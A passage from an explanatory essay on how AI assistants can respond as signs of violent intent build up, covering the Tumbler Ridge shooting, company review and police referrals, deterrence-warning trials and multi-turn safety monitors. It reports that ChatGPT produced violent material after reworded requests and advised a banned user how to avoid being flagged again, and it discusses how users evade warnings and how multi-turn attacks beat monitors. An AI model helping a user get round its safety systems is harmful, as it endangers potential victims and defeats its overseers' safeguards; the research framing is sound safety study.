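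There is some reason to wait for tests before assuming such features work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, covers the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had announced in August. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of the discussions triggered an alert. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Its tests came before the October measures, so they don't show how well those measures work.

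### What ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge shooter

OpenAI was under great pressure when it made these changes. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She went on to kill five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts 27 wounded.

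OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, months before the shooting, according to a lawsuit that Bond describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI deactivated the account, but she opened a second one and carried on. The company says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting.

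In September 2026 Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, published the first description of what the two accounts contained. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed large parts of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine didn't disclose its sources. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, so most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's replies comes from one reporter.

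According to him, ChatGPT sometimes objected or refused, but when Van Rootselaar repeated her requests or changed them slightly, it produced the violent material it had just declined to write. When she described what had happened to her first account, ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the content and advised her on how to avoid a repeat. Her last exchanges with it, on the day of the attack, were about what time of the school day shootings happen and the timing of well-known past ones.

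Those last questions show why an assistant should grow more cautious as warning signs add up. A worried parent or a criminology student might ask the same things, and an assistant that looked only at those messages would find little wrong with them. They are more worrying when they follow long fantasies about mass killing. The failed refusals also support growing caution, because if ChatGPT had stayed wary after refusing, it would have recognised the reworded request as another attempt to get what it had just refused.

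Supporters of waiting can reply that ChatGPT also failed by their standard. If Follman's account is right, some of its earlier replies contained violent tactical material that it should have withheld from anyone, whatever they seemed likely to do. I agree that the case is partly about failures to refuse, and nobody knows whether better replies would have prevented the attack. But it is hard to explain what ChatGPT did wrong on the final day by that standard alone, because by then the user was asking only for the sort of fact that appears in news reports.

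The case also exposes a weakness in the safeguards OpenAI has since built. A safety summary helps only if the system can connect it to the person who is writing. Someone who opens a new account after a ban may well start without one, so the ban can deprive the assistant of the history that would have made it careful. OpenAI has said that it now detects repeat offenders better, but it hasn't explained whether a summary carries over to a user's new account.

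ChatGPT's replies in some other cases seem to have been more cautious. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, following two shootings. According to PBS, the company then said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals. If that is accurate, pointing people towards help was not enough. An assistant can recommend a counsellor and still ignore the earlier messages when it answers the next question, whereas growing more cautious requires taking them into account in that answer too.

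It is hard to say how common such users are. In April, Mother Jones (2026) quoted an unnamed specialist in threat assessment, the work of judging whether someone is likely to carry out an attack. The specialist had seen several cases in which a chatbot played a striking part, and thought more people might be vulnerable than the field had expected. The investigations were confidential, so outsiders can't check how large a part the chatbots played.

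### Leaving the suspicion to human reviewers

Another way to take warning signs seriously is for the assistant to carry on as normal while people at the company read the conversation and decide whether to act. A reviewer can spend an hour on a difficult case and consult a colleague. Reviewers can also do things that an assistant can't safely do alone, such as calling the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews warning signs in context. Automated tools pick out messages that may break its rules. Trained staff then read them alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour, because the tools can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person meant. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible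 risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. People can appeal against bans.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's automated system flagged the violent conversations eight months before the attack. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Managers decided against it because they didn't see a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

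In lawsuits filed in September, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this and told NPR that public relations played no part in such decisions. Chief executive Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities. OpenAI says it would refer that first account under its current rules, so by its own present standards the reviewers had enough information and the decision was wrong. Van Rootselaar kept talking to ChatGPT afterwards, when only its replies could have made a difference.

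Other cases have gone better. OpenAI's alert to the FBI led to the prosecution of the Florida man who wrote that he would shoot his former girlfriend. Anthropic also reported a user in Florida, as Wilkins recounts in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). The company's monitoring software flagged the conversations of a woman in Bonita Springs who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read them, the company judged the threat credible, and the police arrested her. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary. Wilkins doesn't report what Claude replied, so it's unclear whether it tried to calm her or went along with her.

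Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts this as one of two reports Anthropic made to police within six weeks. The other concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

In all of these cases, the user had allegedly stated a violent intention outright. Reviewers need evidence that strong before they call the police, since a mistaken report can do serious damage. One of the two examples that OpenAI linked to in October involves a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that he had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet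 and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

That complaint matters for the proposal that the assistant should carry on as normal. When a user talks about killing for two months, the assistant's replies may calm him or encourage him. If the assistant stays agreeable because being suspicious is someone else's job, it may help create the danger the reviewers are looking for. Its agreeableness also makes the transcript harder to interpret afterwards.

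OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that its referrals have helped disrupt violent plots. It linked to the Brazilian case in support, although the farmer was already in custody before July. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many arrests followed, how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter, or how many users the cases came from. Two hundred could be most of the serious threats on ChatGPT or a small fraction of them, and the total doesn't show how many of the people referred were harmless. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of these numbers.

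Reviewers may also be unable to keep up. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of people who cannot get through the disturbing material among millions of messages. This is plausible. If one in 100,000 of a hundred million daily conversations needed a person's attention, reviewers would have a thousand to read every day, and some would concern plans for that same evening.

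Review does have one advantage over early action by the assistant, because an assistant that carries on normally continues to collect evidence. A user who notices that the assistant has become guarded may stop revealing his plans, or move to another company's product where nobody knows about him. OpenAI's ban on the first Tumbler Ridge account had a similar effect, since the company lost sight of the user.

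That is a good reason to prefer small changes in the assistant's replies to dramatic ones, but I don't think it justifies making no change. Whatever duty to warn the law eventually imposes on companies, there will be a wide gap between the first reasonable suspicion and the certainty a police report requires. Many conversations will stay in that gap for weeks. During that time, reviewers can do little except keep reading, but an assistant can leave out a detail or refuse to help with part of a plan.

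### The man asking about the gym, and his next chat

An assistant that grows more cautious would treat the first two messages about the breakup as it would anyone's. It would respond directly to the remark that she will regret leaving, then explain that gyms should keep their members' attendance private. By the fifth message, it has enough reason to leave out the class time and the parking. It should tell him that it won't help work out where she will be, and return to how he is coping. Nothing he has written comes close to justifying an automatic end to the chat or a call to the police.

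The next morning he opens a new chat and asks only what time the class ends. ChatGPT would presumably look it up for him unless it had a safety summary, in which case it might hold back again. But OpenAI reserves these summaries for rare, high-risk situations, and one bitter sentence followed by two questions about a gym may not qualify.

If the system did write a note, the wording would matter a great deal. "Is tracking his former partner" would be a guess based on the recorded fact that he "asked when his former partner's gym class ends", and a model reading it the next day would have no information about the box of her belongings in his car. Either note would lead to a strangely guarded reply to a simple question, and he would find the time on the gym's website. A dangerous man would do the same, so the caution achieves very little for that one question.

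It could do more a week later, if he asked for help writing to a woman who had stopped answering him. Thousands of people ask for that, and an assistant with no memory of him would write the message. One that knew about the gym might first suggest that he leave her alone.

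## The case for asking, warning or steering before refusing

A sensible friend who had heard about the breakup and the gym would probably ask the man whether his ex knew he was coming, rather than look up the class times or walk out of the room. People who favour mild early action want an assistant to start similarly, and to refuse only if that fails or if the request is too dangerous to fulfil for anyone.

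People who favour asking, warning or steering first agree with supporters of growing caution that warning signs matter, but they focus less on how much help to withdraw than on what the assistant can change or find out. A man who is angry and undecided may think again if someone points out that she would be frightened. A timetable or a flat refusal gives him no reason to reconsider, and the assistant learns nothing from either. If it asks him a question, he may mention the box.

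Mild responses also burden honest users less than refusals do. Under the test in the previous section, caution is worthwhile when the odds that a user means harm exceed $c/r$, the burden on an honest user divided by the harm prevented. If a question imposes a hundredth of the burden of a refusal and prevents as much harm, it can be worthwhile at odds a hundred times lower. But a question usually prevents less harm, because the user can ignore it, so the case for mild responses depends on how often they change what people do.

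OpenAI already wants its models to ask and steer for ordinary reasons. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the October Model Spec, a model should ask for clarification where needed, offer safer alternatives, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Researchers have also trained a monitor, TrajSafe, to choose among such responses.

The wording matters a great deal. Each device could go well or badly as a reply to the man who asks when his former partner's class ends:

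| Device | A good wording | A bad wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Does she know you're coming?" | "Are you stalking her?" |
| Warning | "Waiting for her outside could frighten her, even if you only want to talk." | "Stalking is a crime and the police can trace you." |
| Delay | "It sounds like a rough night. Could this wait until you've slept?" | "I can't load the timetable. Try again tomorrow." |
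| Safe completion | "Gyms should keep attendance private, and I won't help work out when she'll be there." | "I can't give you the class time, but the car park fills up just after seven." |
| Steering | "If you have things of hers, a friend could pass them on. I can help you write to the friend." | "Why not write her a long letter about how you feel?" |

### Asking a direct question

A clarifying question helps the assistant distinguish between people who have so far sent the same messages. "Does she know you're coming?" is a good one because the assistant's best reply depends on the answer. If she has agreed to meet him, she can tell him when to come. If she hasn't, he shouldn't surprise her, even if he is bringing a box. He can also answer in a few words without having to defend his character. "Are you stalking her?" is less useful because a stalker will say no as readily as anyone else.

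Talking about suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts, according to the review *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*. Many people hesitate to ask about dangerous intentions in case the question plants the idea, a fear researchers have studied most closely in connection with suicide. The review cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that studies of suicide might increase the risk to participants. According to the review, the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts this worry.

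*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises the strongest single piece of evidence, a randomised trial of a school screening programme by Gould and colleagues. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who didn't. Among students at high risk because of depression, drug use or an earlier suicide attempt, those who answered the questions were less distressed than those in the control group.

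Questions also bring out what people would otherwise leave unsaid. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used statistical language models to estimate from people's written answers how much help they needed. The estimates improved significantly when people were also asked explicitly about suicide, a subject they often don't raise on their own. The paper acknowledges that part of the gain came from how its measure of need was built. But an assistant faces a similar task, since it also has to judge a person's state from typed text.

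An assistant has good reason to ask a user who seems to be in despair whether he is thinking of killing himself. It should ask gently. In *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, an interview study in two regions of India, a minority of women thought that such questions could cause distress or were unacceptable. A clinician who asks can stay with the patient afterwards, but an assistant may be asking in the middle of the night with nobody to follow up, so it needs to know where to send the user for help.

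The evidence is much weaker for asking users about hurting someone else. None of this research covers such questions, and a truthful answer can have worse consequences for the user. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported users to the police over threats, and a user who knows that has a reason to keep quiet.

### Warning people about what they are doing

A warning points out something the user may not have considered, such as the effect on another person or the chance of getting caught. It can work on someone acting on impulse or someone who hasn't admitted to himself what he is doing, but it has little effect on someone who has already weighed and accepted the risk.

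The best experiments come from an Australian team that studies how to deter people from looking for sexual images of children. For *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues ran a working bodybuilding website with an advertisement for an invented pornography site. The advertisement promised women who were only just adults, as a legal stand-in for abusive material. The researchers recruited participants through social media advertising aimed at men aged 18 to 30, and the participants didn't know they were in a study.

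The team randomly assigned the 419 people who clicked on the advertisement either to a control group of 100, who went straight to the entrance page, or to see one of four warnings first. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention programmes, reports that 73% of the control group tried to enter, compared with 48% of those warned that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest. A warning that police could trace IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, worked nearly as well. Warnings about harm to viewers or to the women pictured were less effective.

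The team tested the idea again in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), using an invented site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The trial had 528 participants. Sixty per cent of the control group tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

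A later trial is more useful for designing an assistant, because it tested offers of help as well as threats. In Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, three quarters of the control group tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of the men who saw one of three warnings. One warned of consequences and the other two took a therapeutic approach. Adding a picture didn't help. An assistant may therefore be able to deter some people without threatening them, which matters because it often can't truthfully say that the police will find out.

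These are large effects, but the researchers couldn't see whether the men who turned back went looking somewhere else. They also measured only a single click, by men who had noticed an advertisement moments earlier and had very little invested in it. The man asking about the gym has been thinking about his former partner for weeks. He would also take a warning more personally, because the assistant would be responding to things he had confided, while everyone in a given group who clicked on the advertisement saw the same message.

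The reThink project used warnings and a chatbot outside an experiment. From February 2021, UK users of Pornhub who typed search terms associated with child abuse saw a warning. From March 2022, a simple chatbot with prewritten replies also offered to direct them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) reported that about 101 in every 100,000 searches triggered the warning in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, compared with 80 in July 2022, while it was running, and 88 in July 2023, after the project had switched it off.

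That pattern suggests the chatbot had an effect beyond the warning's, although the project also changed the warning's text in 2023, and searches were falling over the whole period. About 82% of the browsing sessions that triggered any warnings triggered only one, but some of those users might have searched only once anyway, and others may have come back on another device or gone to another site. The researchers had no data from before the first warning appeared, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning alone.

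Very few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, or roughly one for every 1,700 appearances. Users clicked through to the helpline's website 490 times, and the helpline identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that seemed to result from the project. Even a few dozen people seeking help with such a problem may justify a message that takes little effort to show. But an assistant that recommends a counsellor to an angry man should expect that he will usually ignore the suggestion.

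Some of the people who did get in touch were in a panic because they had seen one warning and feared that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so that they could carry on. The chatbot handled only about half of the sampled typed conversations properly. One user wrote that he had searched for the word "child" by accident and wanted to know how to get out. An assistant built on a modern language model could answer him far better than prewritten replies could, but it would still have alarmed him first.

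Pornhub's warning appeared after a user searched for something forbidden. ConvoWizard, a browser tool, is closer to early action because it warns people in an online argument before anyone has become abusive. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested it with volunteers on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum (*Thread With Caution*, 2022). A model used the discussion so far to estimate the chance that the next comment would be uncivil. If the estimate was above 0.55, the tool displayed a warning that the conversation seemed tense. It updated its assessment every five seconds as the user drafted a reply.

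Forty-seven people used the tool for a month and completed a survey, in which 54% said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. Fourteen of them then finished a two-month experiment in which the tool showed no warnings in about half of the discussions they joined, chosen at random. In discussions the model rated as risky, participants spent an average of 189.5 seconds on a reply when they saw the warning and 174.2 seconds when they didn't. When they saw the warning, the estimated risk of their drafts tended to fall slightly as they wrote, whereas without it the risk tended to rise.

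Those results are encouraging for users who are getting angry but don't want to be cruel, though they come from a small group of volunteers who were probably already worried about incivility. Chang and colleagues excluded newcomers who might be trolls, since a troll could try to trigger the warning on purpose. Even a well-meaning participant described rewording a reply until the warning colour went away. On a forum that may produce a kinder comment, but a man planning harm who learns which phrases prompt a warning from an assistant can avoid them without changing his plan.

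The most common complaint was false alarms, which 62% of participants called a frequent problem. The researchers had carefully worded the warnings to describe tension in the conversation without blaming anyone or telling users what to post. People still found repeated warnings annoying, and one participant began to ignore them. If an AI assistant warned everyone who mentioned an ex, its users would soon start skipping the warnings.

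### Putting the answer off

Delay prevents harm if the wish to do it fades before the opportunity does. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes that suicidal thoughts can change rapidly. Anger after a breakup can also change rapidly. A person who sleeps before acting may no longer want to act. The assistant can suggest a break, or it can set the practical question aside for a few messages and return to something the user said earlier.

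None of the trials above tested delay separately. ConvoWizard users spent an extra 15 seconds because they chose to reread and reword their drafts, which is better evidence for reflection than for making people wait. A delay does nothing to stop a man who plans to harm someone next Thursday, and it can badly hurt someone with an urgent need. For example, a woman who asks how to leave a violent partner's house tonight needs the answer immediately, though she may sound frightened, angry and secretive.

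The assistant should also tell the user that the delay is deliberate. Pretending that it can't load the timetable would waste an honest user's evening on retries and wouldn't stop a dishonest one, who would use another website. It would also break Anthropic's rule that Claude must tell users when it isn't fully helping.

OpenAI announced a much firmer combination of warning and delay on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT will interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material, explain the consequences and point the user towards help. OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, but keep specialist support available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's advisers included the charity that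 runs Stop It Now and the reThink evaluation's lead author, Joel Scanlan.

These measures come after a forbidden request, so they aren't early action, and it is too soon to know how well they work. They do avoid two weaknesses of the Pornhub warning. The pause stops a user from trying another phrase in the same account, and he can still reach support during the day when he may most want to talk to someone. The same pause would be much too harsh for a man who has asked about parking.

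### Giving part of the answer, or a better goal

A safe completion is easy to write when someone asks about household chemicals, because a list of things not to mix is useful without instructions for mixing them. It is harder when the request is for a single fact. The assistant can't partly answer the man who asks for a class time, so it can offer only general information about how gyms treat their members' privacy.

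Leaving out the dangerous part takes more care than it seems to. In the bad wording above, the assistant withholds the time of the class but reveals it by describing when the car park fills up. A safe completion also gives a dangerous user no reason to change his mind, though it limits what he learns.

Steering tries to do that by offering the user another way to get what he legitimately wants. If the man wants to return a box, a mutual friend can take it. An honest user may be better off than if he had received the timetable, since he avoids an awkward scene in a car park. Steering works best for the gym conversation because the assistant doesn't have to decide whether the man is harmless. Either way, its suggestion gives him a way to return the box without helping him get closer to her.

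Steering fails when the assistant misjudges the user's goal or suggests a new one that is nearly as bad. For example, if a man wants to go to the gym to see a woman who has stopped answering him, helping him write her a long letter about his feelings instead would still lead to another unwanted approach. Steering is also irritating when the user has a good reason for his original request and the assistant keeps changing the subject. He should be able to say so and get a direct answer.

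Sometimes it is better for the assistant to steer the user towards a conversation with another person. ThroughLine, a start-up that directs chatbot users in distress to helplines, is developing a chatbot for people who show early signs of violent extremism. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Companies Gear To Tackle Extremism With An Intervention Tool* reports that the company is exploring the project with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative that began after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Experts on extremism are helping to train the chatbot, which would refer users to human services. ThroughLine already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has a network of more than 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

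Supporters of the project argue that people tell chatbots things they would hide from other people, so a company that ends the chat may cut them off just as they begin to open up. The magazine also cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that heavy-handed moderation often drives sympathisers of extremist groups to less regulated platforms. Both points are reasons to keep the person talking, but they aren't evidence that the new chatbot will persuade anyone, and it had produced no results when the magazine described it.

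### Users who lie

Asking can be useful even though some people who mean harm will give an innocent explanation. Research on suicide suggests that not everyone conceals their intentions, even when they have strong reasons to. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes that some patients disclose their suicidal thoughts when asked, some are ambivalent and hold part of them back, and some have made up their minds and try to hide everything. Asking can get at least a partial answer from the first two groups.

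It can be useful even if most dangerous users lie. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds that the man means harm are 1 to 100 when the assistant asks why he wants to go to the gym:

| His answer | Harmless users who give it | Dangerous users who give it | New odds that he means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believable, harmless reason | 90% | 60% | 1 to 150 |
| Annoyance, or no answer | 9% | 20% | 1 to 45 |
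| He wants to confront her | 1% | 20% | 1 to 5 |

Asking users why they want something helps mainly because a minority reveal a worrying aim. A believable reason is only weak evidence that a user means no harm, because liars give such reasons too. The assistant should therefore relax slightly after a good answer and become much more careful after a bad one.

If every dangerous user lied well, the first row would be 90% and 100%, and a believable reason would leave the odds almost unchanged, at 1 to 90. Everyone who got annoyed would be harmless, so an assistant that treated annoyance as a sign of guilt would punish only honest people. It therefore shouldn't read much into annoyance unless it has evidence that dangerous users get annoyed more often than honest ones.

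A false answer also limits what the liar can plausibly ask for next. Suppose a man says he needs to know when a woman's class ends so he can return a box. The assistant can suggest leaving it at the front desk, which will take it at any hour, and he then has to explain why he still needs to know when her class ends. If he later asks which car is hers, the request doesn't fit his story, and the assistant has better grounds for refusing than it had before he told it. This works only if the assistant fits its help to the purpose he gave, because if it hands over the timetable once he mentions a box, any plausible story would be enough to get it.

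A determined user can open a new chat with a better story, or copy one that worked for somebody else. Asking questions is therefore a poor defence against people who have already decided to cause harm, and the assistant has to rely on withholding help from them.

An assistant should ask a question only if it can think of a realistic answer that would change its reply. If a user asks for detailed instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the assistant should refuse whatever he says about his job, since it can't check his answer and a single successful lie could be disastrous. Asking why he wants to know would suggest that a good enough reason exists. It would also waste an honest scientist's time and give a dishonest user practice at inventing credentials.

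The same test helps keep the assistant from asking too many questions. Once the man has said that his former partner doesn't know he is coming, the assistant knows enough to suggest the friend. It gains nothing by asking what is in the box, why the relationship ended or whether he can prove any of it. Asking again because it didn't like the first answer is worse, since he will conclude, correctly, that it had already made up its mind. If the assistant is still unsure after one question whether to give him the class time, it should decline that part plainly and stop questioning him.

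## How well harmful intent can be forecast from a conversation

An assistant that acts on warning signs needs a rough idea of how likely the user is to mean harm. If its estimate is badly wrong, it will burden many honest users and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Researchers first tested such forecasts on arguments between people, and later on chats with assistants.

### Arguments between people

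Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, tested whether the first two comments of an initially polite discussion between Wikipedia editors reveal that it will end in a personal attack. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so the team used software to pick out likely cases and paid people to check them. They collected 1,270 discussions and paired each one that ended in a personal attack with one from the same page that stayed civil.

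Volunteers who read only the opening comment and first reply of two discussions correctly picked the one that later led to an attack 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model based on politeness and types of opening remark was right 61.6% of the time, or 64.9% when a toxicity score was added. Direct questions and comments that began with "you" were more common before an attack, while greetings, thanks and hedged opinions were more common in discussions that stayed civil. Some discussions seemed likely to turn nasty but didn't, because somebody stayed calm or made amends.

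Seven years later, much larger models had improved on this only modestly. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Half of the discussions ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness. The models updated their forecasts after every comment, and a single forecast above the threshold counted as an alarm. The best model, Google's Gemma 2, classified 71.0% of the discussions correctly. It flagged 76.1% of the discussions that turned hostile, on average 3.9 comments ahead, but also raised an alarm in 34.2% of the civil ones.

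The team also measured whether a model withdraws an alarm by the end of the discussion. Their figures imply that Gemma 2 withdrew about half of its false alarms and about a sixth of its correct ones. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of growing caution, since it suggests that a forecaster can withdraw an alarm when a tense conversation calms down. Context helped more with changing forecasts than with making them. Models that couldn't use the earlier discussion were at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but they withdrew more correct alarms than false ones.

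### Forecasting when an assistant will give a harmful answer

A forecasting system for AI assistants needs an event to predict. The Reddit models predicted whether a moderator would remove a comment, and most researchers who study assistants use the assistant's first harmful reply. Their systems therefore predict when the assistant will fail rather than what the user will do after the chat. That failure depends on how well the developer trained the assistant as well as on the user.

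Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, describe a monitor that tries to raise the alarm before the assistant complies with a harmful request. It reads the assistant's hidden states, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. At each turn, meaning a user's message and the reply to it, SafeDream works as follows:

1. Before the assistant replies, SafeDream reduces its hidden states to 69 numbers, some of which track the model's tendency to refuse.
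2. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. SafeDream adds the evidence from this turn to a running total, and raises the alarm if the total is high enough.
4. If the total is in a doubtful range, SafeDream simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages typical of attackers and eight times with harmless ones. It raises the alarm if the attackers' messages would push the total up much further.

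The running total follows a standard method for detecting a change in a noisy signal:

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\Lambda_t-\kappa).$$

Here $G_t$ is the total after turn $t$, $\Lambda_t$ is the risk score converted to log-odds, and $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The total rises when a turn looks riskier than usual and falls when it looks safer, but never drops below zero. Suspicion can build up from several weak signs and later fade.

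Yan and colleagues define the *detection lead* as the turn at which the assistant first complies minus the turn at which the alarm sounds. Their largest test set contained about 30,000 simulated attacks, averaging about five turns. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write harmless conversations on the same topics. SafeDream caught 88.7% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 7.9% and an average lead of 1.11 turns. On two other sets it caught about 90%, with leads of 1.20 and 1.06 turns.

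The simulated futures provided much of the lead, which fell to 0.53 turns without them. When SafeDream simulated only attacks, with no harmless futures for comparison, false alarms rose to 25.6%. A forecaster that considers only harmful outcomes will flag many harmless conversations as dangerous.

The lead also depends heavily on what counts as complying. Yan and colleagues count the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers mark as harmful as compliance. If one classifier is enough, the average lead becomes −1.53 turns, so the alarm typically comes after the harmful reply. Rival systems also do worse by that standard, and SafeDream still outperforms them, but a developer couldn't rely on it for early warning without first deciding which replies are harmful. The tests covered only one small model, and a detector may partly learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing in the harmless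 conversations.

A policy of waiting doesn't require advance warning. SafeDream checks the conversation before the assistant replies, so an alarm on the turn when the assistant would have complied still comes in time to block the answer. Earlier warning is useful only if the assistant is meant to try something milder first, such as asking a question.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* introduces RECAST, a system that estimates after each turn the probability that the conversation will become unsafe one, two or three turns later. RECAST needs to look ahead because it reads a turn only after the assistant has replied. The paper reports that RECAST uses only the text, so it can monitor a model whose internal states are inaccessible. The researchers assembled 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. They made many of the harmless ones by rewriting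 the dangerous turns of an attack to be about safety.

RECAST warned of 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. The rates varied a good deal by subject:

| Subject | Failures forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 77.1% | 4.5% |
| Physical harm | 88.6% | 16.5% |
| Privacy violations | 94.3% | 24.6% |

The man who asks about his former partner's gym would fall under physical harm or privacy, where false alarms are common. False alarms are also more frequent in long conversations, which give a forecasting system more evidence but more chances to misread some of it. RECAST forecast 79.4% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns, and 93.2% with a false alarm rate of 19.3% in those of eight turns or more.

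RECAST forecast nearly nine failures in ten from a fixed set of conversations, but it stopped a much smaller share of live attacks. These succeeded 71.5% of the time without any defence and 45.9% of the time with RECAST. The live attacks included two methods that the researchers had kept out of the training data, which may partly explain the weaker result.

The first message of a conversation often contains no evidence of harmful intent, which also limits how early a forecast can be made. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines the risk of the latest message with evidence from earlier turns. It could detect over 70% of multi-turn attacks only at the second turn or later.

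### Forecasting the rest of a reply

*AERIC* (2026) presents a method for predicting whether a reply is about to become harmful, based on the model's hidden states as it writes. The method looks ahead by a few words instead of a few turns. It is mainly useful for replies that contain no obviously dangerous words, such as bad medical advice in a kind tone. Replies that keep agreeing with a user's fixation might be a similar case.

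AERIC combines the scores from three small functions and smooths them over time. The first estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second measures signs that the reply is supportive or calming, and a high score makes an alarm less likely. The third measures how far the reply has moved away from safe answers to the same prompt.

On DiaSafety, a test set of 1,094 dialogue examples in which the danger depends on context, AERIC's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.72, depending on the model it was reading. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of harmful advice, AERIC reached 0.83 to 0.86. Adding the score for supportive replies raised AUROC on the advice set from 0.69 to 0.84 in one model. A monitor also needs to look for evidence that a reply is harmless, because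 many replies that sound alarming are fine.

The researchers then set a threshold that gave false alarms on at most 10% of safe examples in a separate calibration set. At that threshold, AERIC raised the alarm within the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer for 47% to 74% of harmful prompts. On average, the alarm would have kept 24 to 42 tokens from the user. The test prompts were all harmful, so they don't show whether the 10% limit would hold outside the calibration set. *AERIC* also leaves open what an assistant should do after an alarm, but lists some options: stopping, asking a clarifying question, switching to a safer way of answering and calling in a person.

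A related system, GAUGE, tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to emotional words as it writes. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, report an AUROC of 0.67 for it on DiaSafety, even though they calibrated it on that dataset's training examples. They warn that a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might score as dangerous because it contains sad words. A monitor with this weakness would interfere most with replies to people who need sympathy.

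### The shape of a conversation

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to forecast trouble from the path a conversation takes. They converted each message into a long list of numbers and treated it as a point in space, with messages of similar wording or meaning close together. They then measured features of the path from message to message, including its length, how directly it led from start to end, and when it made sudden jumps.

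Researchers generated 7,525 simulated attacks on four models and trained simple classifiers to predict which would succeed. The classifiers achieved an AUROC of 0.99, but almost all of that performance came from the number of turns. Attacks stopped once they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit. The classifiers had mostly learned that short conversations were successful attacks, which would be useless to a monitor that has to act before a conversation ends.

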